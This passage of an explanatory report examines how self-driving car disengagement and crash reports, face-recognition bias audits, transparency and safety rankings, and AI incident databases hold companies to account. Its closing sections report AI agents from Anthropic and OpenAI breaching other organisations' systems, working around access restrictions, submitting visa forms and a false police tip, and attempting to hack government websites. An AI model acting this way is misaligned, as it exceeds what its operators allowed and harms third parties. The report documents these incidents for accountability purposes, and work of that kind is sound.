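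The choice of roads could matter as much. If a car needs help once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 20,000 on the highway, a company that does 80 percent of its testing in the city gets about 1,200 miles per disengagement. With the same software, a company that does 80 percent on the highway gets about 4,200. Sherwood News notes that a company could also drive easy miles in California and do its harder testing elsewhere. Claims Journal reported that Arizona and Florida had become testing hubs partly because they did not require disclosure. Choosing easy roads resembles surgeons' selection of patients, except that it leaves nobody without treatment. The main drawback is that readers learn little from the published figure about how the car handles a city.

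Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, said that measuring companies by disengagements created an "odd incentive", because test drivers would feel pressure when deciding whether to switch the system on. It would be more dangerous if the same pressure made them slow to take back control. Urmson was describing a risk and did not report any cases of it. He also had a reason to dislike the measure, because Aurora did most of its 39,729 test miles in 2019 with a human driving and relied heavily on simulation, neither of which would improve its disengagement figure.

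### What companies and researchers made of the reports

Companies criticized the reports but also used them as advertising. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had fallen by half, to 0.09 per 1,000 miles. A year later it said the measure gave no relevant insight into its technology. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called it a "myth" that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use, but Cruise promoted its own rate the following year. The criticisms may still be right, but the companies seem to have objected less when their own rates looked good.

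Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in self-driving vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were disingenuous because the companies did not adequately explain their disengagements. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier study that supports him, which found that the reports were repetitive and often lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what had happened. The department is partly to blame. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), it gave companies no set categories for causes, so each research team had to invent its own. Before 2018, some companies also did not clearly distinguish disengagements initiated by the software from those initiated by the test driver.

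*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* describes other work which found that disengagements by the software became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of takeovers by drivers stayed high. The researchers thought that drivers still did not trust the cars. But the drivers may have been right to keep taking over, because software can report only the failures it detects. As engineers fix those, more of the remaining errors will be ones that only a human notices.

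There is also little evidence that companies with fewer disengagements per mile had safer cars. One of the earlier studies found that accidents rose with the number of miles cars drove themselves, but accidents would rise with mileage for any car.

The reports also covered a shrinking share of the driving, because companies did not have to report disengagements once they moved from a testing permit to a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists only Waymo as operating such a service and reports that it drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together logged about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

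### The measures that replaced disengagements

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in new rules adopted on April 28, 2026. Companies had argued that disengagements had less to do with safety than the alternatives did, and the department agreed. It now requires monthly reports of miles driven, which the old rules did not require for commercial services, and of three kinds of events:

| Event | What counts |
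|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely |
| Hard braking | On a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, a car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second |

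Companies still have to judge which events to report as system failures. If a car with no broken parts misjudges a cyclist and the test driver takes over, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The definition includes "degraded" performance, which might cover this case, but a company that reads it narrowly will have a better record than one that reads it broadly.

Reporting hard braking requires much less judgment because sensors can measure it. Hard braking is also relevant to safety, since 58 percent of the self-driving car crashes reported to the department from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But braking for a child counts the same as braking for a plastic bag. Companies must list the type of object that triggered the braking. The department also proposed making them explain the cause of each event, but dropped the proposal after companies objected to the work involved.

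A stop does not count as an immobilization if the car later continues by itself, or if a remote worker gives it advice without driving it, so the definition could leave out some very visible failures. When San Francisco lost power on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and the city's dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold during one call to Waymo. According to the Assembly's paper, the cars ultimately completed their trips, so many of these stops might not have counted. The new reports are still an improvement, because the department previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

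### Federal crash reports by company

A crash is easier to define than a disengagement. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to drive without human help, and driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human pays attention. NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name.

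A crash can count if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Without this rule, a crash would not count if the system switched itself off just before impact. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its system shutting down.

Tesla accounted for 2,308 of more than 2,600 reported crashes involving driver assistance systems, or almost 90 percent, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. It was also the largest maker of cars with these systems in the American market. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says companies do not have to report how many cars they have made or how far those cars have driven, so these data alone are not enough to calculate crash rates.

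Adjusting for miles driven would not make the driver assistance figures comparable either. Some makers' cars automatically send them data about a crash almost immediately. Other makers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and may never learn that the assistance was on. Like a hospital that scans more patients for blood clots, a maker that learns of more of its crashes will look more dangerous. The problem is smaller for driverless taxis, which record a lot of data and whose operators usually learn of crashes quickly.

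The public also sees less than the regulator does. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the description of what happened, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. These are the details readers most need to judge whether the software was at fault. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe an investigation that identified three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's two driver assistance systems was reportedly on. They ask how much the public can learn from redacted records. If a company withholds the software version, readers may be unable to tell whether a problem is in an old system or the one it is selling now.

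NHTSA loosened the order in an amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report less severe ones monthly. They have to report minor crashes of automated driving systems only if property damage exceeds a set amount. Usually only one company has to report each crash, which removes duplicates. These changes make it risky to compare counts from before and after June 2025. For example, a company's total could fall just because of the new damage threshold.

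In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed that the order survived but complained that the amendment did little about underreporting. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years, and Consumer Reports (2026) supported the request. The agency had also planned a regulation to make the requirement permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. If the federal order ends, California will keep requiring crash reports on the same terms.

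### What Cruise left out

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to run its driverless taxis commercially around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath it and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over.

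Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The company also faced claims that it showed a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging began. The DMV then took away Cruise's driverless-car permits.

Cruise's penalties for withholding information came to about $2.1 million. It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024, Newsday reported. In November it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, according to Claims Journal (2024). Both were part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a charge as long as the company keeps to the terms. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service in self-driving cars, fined Cruise another $112,500.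 Losing its permits probably hurt the company more than the fines did. Cruise suspended driverless service nationwide and never regained permission to run cars without a driver in California, and General Motors eventually abandoned the taxi business.

Cruise reported the crash but hid the dragging, which showed how badly the car had performed after the first impact. A table of crashes by company would not have exposed the omission, because Cruise's count was the same either way. The dragging belonged in the crash description, which companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public. It is also unclear whether publication gave Cruise a reason to hide the dragging, since the company had plenty to fear from regulators.

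### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had submitted multiple reports several months or more after the crashes. The order had generally required reports within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA followed up with formal letters in September and October, including *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), but had not announced a finding by then.

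Late reports can distort published figures even if every crash eventually appears. Tesla files so many of the driver assistance reports that a delay of a few months in its filings could make crashes seem to be falling nationwide. Anyone tracking trends in the data should therefore leave out the most recent months or check how much earlier totals grew as late reports arrived.

### Crash rates, and whether publication made cars safer

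Crashes per mile are a better measure than disengagements or crash counts. Waymo publishes these rates for its driverless cars, alongside estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Outsiders can check the crashes it lists against its reports to NHTSA, but the mileage figures come from the company. California's new mileage reports will provide a second record for part of its driving, though Waymo files those reports too.

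The crash figures for human drivers are harder to check. Waymo has to report many small collisions that a human driver would never mention to the police, so comparing all crashes would be unfair to Waymo unless the human figure allowed for unreported ones. Crashes that set off an airbag or seriously injure someone are a fairer basis because people report a larger share of them, but they are rare. The Assembly's paper counts 927 crashes that self-driving car companies reported in the previous 12 months, but only seven that caused serious injuries and two that caused deaths since 2021. Most companies' rates for serious crashes would therefore be based on one event or none, much like the death rates of New York's smallest heart surgery programs.

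There seems to be no study of whether publishing these reports by name made self-driving cars safer. Waymo's disengagement rate fell while its reports were public, but the company was improving its software anyway. California required reports from the start of its testing program, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Comparing California with Arizona would not help much, because a company can run the same software in both states.

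The clearest safety changes followed action by regulators. NHTSA opened an investigation after complaints that Cruise's cars braked too hard, and closed it in 2024 after Cruise recalled and corrected the software. Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars a month after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Regulators could have acted in both cases even if the crash reports had been confidential, so neither recall is evidence that publicly naming the company improved safety.

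## AI companies named in bias audits and transparency rankings

Outsiders can test an AI product themselves, much as federal inspectors look for violations at mines. With self-driving cars, they mostly rely on the company's own records. The best-known outside test of AI products is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It measured how often face analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, mistook women for men or men for women.

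Buolamwini and Gebru's photographs included similar numbers of men and women, and of people with lighter and darker skin. The software was wrong about 1 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men and up to 35 percent of the time for darker-skinned women. In December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed and told them when it would come out. The New York Times reported the results on February 9, 2018, and the published paper named all three companies.

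### Error rates before and after

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018, 15 months after the original, and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is each product's error rate for darker-skinned women, the group every product handled worst, minus its error rate for the group it handled best.

| | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
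|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

At the three companies named in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was already low and fell by at most 0.3 points.

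IBM's test of its new version found an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99 percent, which probably left out many of the faces that were hardest to classify.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. With only five companies, the three named ones would have the three smallest gaps one time in ten even if naming had no effect, because there are ten ways to pick three companies out of five.

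The improvement at the named companies is more convincing, because it was large and quick, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they released their new versions. The evidence that publicity was necessary is weaker. IBM released its update 66 days after receiving the paper and already had new results to show when the study came out, so it must have started work before publication. It may have been responding to the private warning or to the publicity it knew was coming, or it may have started before receiving the paper. As in Wisconsin's hospitals, the effects of private feedback and publicity are hard to separate.

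After *Actionable Auditing* named Amazon, the company released a new version of its software. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested that version in October 2019 on a different set of photographs and found a gap of 0.5 points, compared with 31.4 in the earlier audit. Clarifai, which no earlier public audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. The change of photographs makes Amazon's two results hard to compare exactly, but it is unlikely to explain such a large fall. The small gaps on new faces also suggest that Microsoft and Amazon had not merely tuned their software to the original photographs.

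### Tasks the earlier audits left out

*Saving Face* also covered four tasks that the earlier audits had not measured. The researchers used 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, with 20 celebrities from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. The table shows the percentage-point gap in accuracy between the groups each product handled best and worst.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
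|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying gender | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Estimating age to within eight years | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the gap on the task that auditors had named them for, but their software was far worse at estimating age for darker-skinned women than for other groups. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to improve their software only on the tasks that auditors measure.

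The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Nobody had measured the age gap before the audits, so it may have shrunk too. Age is also harder to identify than gender, which leaves more room for differences between groups. Microsoft was right about age 74 percent of the time and Amazon 58 percent, while both were right about gender more than 99 percent of the time. With only 20 people in each group, a few celebrities who look young for their age could noticeably change the result. The other tasks don't show a consistent pattern of neglect either, since Microsoft's and Amazon's software was worst at detecting the smiles of lighter-skinned men.

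Face software still had other biases after gender classification improved. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including some that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A false match can lead the police to the wrong person, which is usually a more serious error than getting someone's gender wrong.

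All these results describe products that are many years old. After the protests for racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell its own to the police until there was a federal law. Microsoft and Amazon had already nearly closed the gap the auditors had publicized, so these decisions probably had more to do with how the police might use the software than with its error rates in classifying gender.

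### Scores for transparency

Some researchers instead rank AI companies by what they disclose. A company that reports less gets a worse score, as in England's 2016 league table of hospitals' openness. But a company can improve its score by publishing more without making its product any safer.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers developers of foundation models, the large AI models that companies adapt to many uses. A team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scores each developer on whether it discloses 100 things about how it built its model, how the model works and how people use it. The team scored ten companies for the first edition in 2023, and the best scores were only 47 to 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

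The average score in Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025 (40 in the team's paper). There seems to be no 2026 edition yet.

The rise in scores in 2024 mostly reflects more disclosure. The criteria were the same as in 2023, and the eight companies in both editions gained an average of 19 points, so new companies can't explain most of it. Gains varied widely, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one. It is unclear how much of the rise the index caused, because there was no comparison group and companies had other reasons to disclose more.

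The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The team added new criteria and made several old ones stricter, and four of the 13 companies were new to the index. Suppose the four averaged 20 points. The other nine must then have averaged:

(13 × 41 − 4 × 20) / 9 = 50

In that case, the new companies would account for about half of the 17-point fall. They can't account for all of it, because the second- and third-highest scores were also lower than in 2024, though stricter criteria could explain those lower scores. Applying the 2025 criteria to what companies disclosed in 2024 would show whether they were disclosing less. High scores were still possible under the new criteria, since IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition.

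A company's score may also depend on how much it cooperates. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the Stanford team wrote them for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). In the reports it wrote, the team could easily have missed something that the company would have pointed out.

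*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that large companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent, based on the fact that all five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. Cutler and colleagues found a similar pattern in New York, where hospitals improved after a bad mark but hardly changed after a good one. However, the five companies may have ranked similarly because they have similar trade secrets to protect. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes current practices mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, and less to industry-wide incentives.

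### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. When the first grades came out in 2024, its president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The institute's later *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave "reputational pressure" as part of the aim.

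For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from companies' publications, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The nine companies averaged 1.27 on a scale where 1 is a D and 2 is a C. The table covers the six that were also in the first edition.

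| | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and the text of the Future of Life Institute's full report gives it a C+. The 2026 edition had two new indicators, on major incidents and military work, and one new expert. xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Its lower grade could partly reflect missing information, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators.

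The survey has at least led some companies to disclose more. Five answered it for the December 2025 edition, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) described their participation as a win for transparency. Five answered again in 2026. The institute publishes the answers, which include details of internal whistleblowing policies that some companies had not made public.

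A good policy on paper may not change how a company treats its staff, though. The experts found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing Meta. They also found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records did not match their policies. Grading documents is therefore a poor substitute for checking what companies do, although these findings don't show that the companies wrote the policies to get better grades. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims.

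On its website, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Publishing a whistleblowing policy would take little effort, but restoring earlier promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous would be much harder. The grades did not prevent a retreat from such promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped theirs while the institute was grading them. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic kept its C+, stayed in first place and still had the best grade for its safety framework.

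### Promises to report incidents

One of the index's indicators covers the reporting of serious incidents, such as large-scale misuse, near misses and AI models that scheme against their developers. The experts consider whether a company has promised to report these to governments, other companies or the public, and what it has reported so far. They do not count incidents, so this indicator gives a company no reason to hide them. But it gives only a weak reason to report them, because it is one of ten indicators behind a single grade for information sharing.

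In the December 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. By July 2026, Anthropic had published procedures for identifying incidents and reporting them to the authorities by the legal deadlines. It wrote them to comply with California law and the EU's AI Act, so the index was probably not the main reason. Meta had promised to update its published safety report on a model after a major incident. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, although California law requires it to report some incidents. The institute still found no commitment from xAI.

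The evidence on this indicator was identical for the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. It described Chinese law, which requires them to report illegal content to the authorities. The experts therefore had no evidence to tell the companies apart.

The index also credits companies for publishing reports on misuse. OpenAI had published five of these by October 2024, before the index's first edition, so the index cannot have prompted it to start. These reports mostly describe how the company caught criminals or foreign governments misusing its models, which is less embarrassing than describing its own failures. Companies seldom tell investors about harm from their own systems. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies that had built or used the systems, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent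 of the incidents. The companies may not have broken the law, because they only have to disclose risks that matter to investors.

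## Public tallies of AI incidents by developer

Journalists write about many AI incidents that companies leave out of their securities filings, and several public databases collect the articles. Sean McGregor began building the best known of these, the AI Incident Database, in 2018. He modeled it on the aviation industry's practice of studying past accidents to prevent new ones. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he had hoped companies and governments would contribute their own records, but that they mostly have not.

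### How the databases find incidents

The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system may have played a part. People send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe a new incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions in mid-2026. 123 named contributors had sent 84 percent of the submissions, and most of them passed on articles they happened to read. A company's total therefore depends partly on what a small group of people reads.

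The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident (an event that caused harm), a hazard (one that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. In mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and by mid-September the combined total was about 17,629. The software processes articles in four-day windows, so a lawsuit reported a month after an event can show up as a new incident.

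The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reports already collected by the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. In *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative puts the number of incidents at 1,600 and warns that its team has spot-checked the results but not systematically validated them.

All three rely mainly on news reports to identify the company involved. The AI Incident Database lists each system's alleged developer and deployer, and some of its labels are surprising. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the database listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, according to Allmendinger and colleagues.

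### The most-named developers

An earlier, undated edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 14 percent of incidents to OpenAI and 10 percent to Meta, and lists the developer as unknown in almost half of all reported incidents. The two percentages are shares of incidents since 2015 whose developer was among the ten most frequently reported. "Unknown" is probably one of those ten. If all ten were named companies, the eight besides OpenAI and Meta would have to average 9.5 percent each, almost as much as Meta, which is unlikely. If "Unknown" is included, OpenAI's and Meta's shares of the incidents with an identified developer are about twice as high.

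Allmendinger's team ranked the companies differently, using data up to September 2026. They combined the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor with a third database, and linked more incidents to Google's parent company, Alphabet, than to OpenAI. This may be partly because they counted companies that used an AI system as well as those that built it. Their data include a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, which is a very different kind of event from a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

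Deliberate misuse, such as deepfake scams, made up 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents in the combined data, and the team could not name any company in 45 percent of those misuse cases. The victim of a faked video seldom knows whose software made it, whereas someone who gets a shocking answer from ChatGPT knows which company to blame. A ranking by developer therefore favors companies whose products' output carries no visible brand.

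### What a high count can mean

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters an incident has to pass before a database counts it:

- Someone can detect the harm.
- Someone recognizes it as a failure of AI.
- A record of it exists and survives.
- The record reaches someone who reports it.
- The database picks up the report.
- The incident fits the database's definition.

These six filters divide detection and reporting, the two steps between an event on a hospital ward and an incident report, into smaller steps. Small differences between companies at each filter compound. If 90 percent of one company's incidents pass each filter, 53 percent reach the database. If 70 percent of another's do, only 12 percent reach it, so the second company could have four times as many incidents and still have the lower count.

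A shocking answer from an American chatbot will probably get through all six if it goes viral, but a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't, because no journalist writes about it. The counts therefore partly measure how much a company interests the English-language press.

A developer's incident tally also reflects how many people use its products. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. If the risk per user had stayed the same, its incidents would have increased about sixfold.

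Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from how much chatbots are used, for incidents in which a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, an American user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
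| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses as a share of these conversations | 60% | 33% |

Entries rose sixfold in one database and almost tenfold in the other, while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the number of entries would conclude that chatbots were getting more dangerous.

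The estimates are rough. They rely on OpenAI's figures for how many users discuss suicide and how often its models respond well, and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots are similar. OpenAI measured the responses on deliberately difficult conversations, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones. Mengesha's team gives only a 59 percent probability to its conclusion that use is growing while harm per use is falling.

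### Who has the denominators

To compare developers fairly, researchers would need this kind of exposure data from each of them. For chatbots, that means the number of conversations on dangerous subjects. For agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, it means the number of tasks and how many involved internet access.

The companies have most of these numbers. OpenAI published some of its own, but as of May 2026 Google had not released the equivalent for its Gemini chatbot. Nobody has complete figures for models that people can download and run on their own computers.

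Misuse is even harder to measure, because harm has to be compared with the number of attempts, and criminals don't report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether AI cyberattacks or deepfake scams were becoming more or less harmful per attempt.

The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a poor substitute for an incident rate, because it would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

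Mengesha's team argues that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when researchers compare two periods. This helps researchers follow one company over time, but not rank companies whose incidents reach the press at different rates. Comparisons over time also become unreliable when a company starts searching harder for its own incidents, as Anthropic did in 2026, because the bias is no longer constant.

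### What companies tell investors

Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2 percent of incidents in filings with the SEC. The figure does not cover other kinds of self-reporting.

The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to sort the filings and the incidents into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents, they had the company's filings from before and after the incident. In half of these cases (950), the company had not disclosed even that general type of risk by its next regular filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases.

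Disclosure depended heavily on who was harmed. Filings covered the type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Disclosure has also become more common, with the share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in filings falling from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But a general sentence about AI often counted as covering the risk, and companies rarely added anything specific after an incident.

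Companies may have left these incidents out of their filings because one chatbot failure hardly matters to investors in a company the size of Alphabet. That is more likely than an attempt at secrecy, since most of the incidents had already been in the news.

The study can't show how often companies report incidents elsewhere. A crash that Tesla reported only to the road safety regulator would count as unreported. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private companies. It covers incidents that reached public databases, so it misses those that only the company knows about, for which self-reporting matters most.

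McGregor blames legal liability for companies' reluctance to share incidents. An honest written account of how a product hurt someone helps engineers, but it also helps the injured person's lawyers, who may be able to obtain it in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make products safer, but the incidents would not be added to a public tally.

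### Anthropic's disclosures

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic nonetheless published several reports on its models' misbehavior. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The tests' instructions said there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open.

The number of incidents Anthropic found depended on how thoroughly it searched. It found the first three by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, staff noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing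 else as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, described less serious behavior. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic did not name the affected organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

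The forms included 20 applications for US visas on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that none had been processed when they were discovered.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted another form, this time to the Philadelphia police. It had been making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page was about an unsolved murder. It wrote in the form that it had seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

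The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

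The criticism of the delay is fair, but without Anthropic's search, the police would probably never have known about the tip, and nobody would have criticized the company.

Anthropic had briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the disclosures led the administration to require reports from AI companies.

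### Incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI also disclosed incidents that autumn, including six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior in September. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found other incidents by searching the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents had been using the service to reach pages they could not open directly.

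In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) released tens of thousands of these requests as a dataset. They found that agents looking for ordinary statistics had tried to hack three data providers: a university library in New Mexico, the website Data USA and an Australian government health institute. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded.

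The researchers linked the Australian and Data USA attempts to OpenAI because the targets, methods and timing matched those of a group of agents OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. On the day the researchers published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and the company acknowledged its involvement.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described more than 200,000 requests that agents had made to a US Department of Education website on June 17, including a crude, failed hacking attempt. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents tried to hack the department's website and accessed data from the Census Bureau and the SEC, according to *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and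 tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Agents had also probed Canada's national archives in May and June, using similar methods, but the researchers were not confident enough to name OpenAI in that case. A tally by developer would list the American case under OpenAI and the Canadian one under "unknown", though the same company may have been behind both.

Transluce could find these incidents only because the agents had gone through services that keep public records. If another company's agents contact websites directly, the traces will be in the websites' private logs, and the company will look better than OpenAI for reasons unrelated to safety.

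### Whether searching makes a company look worse

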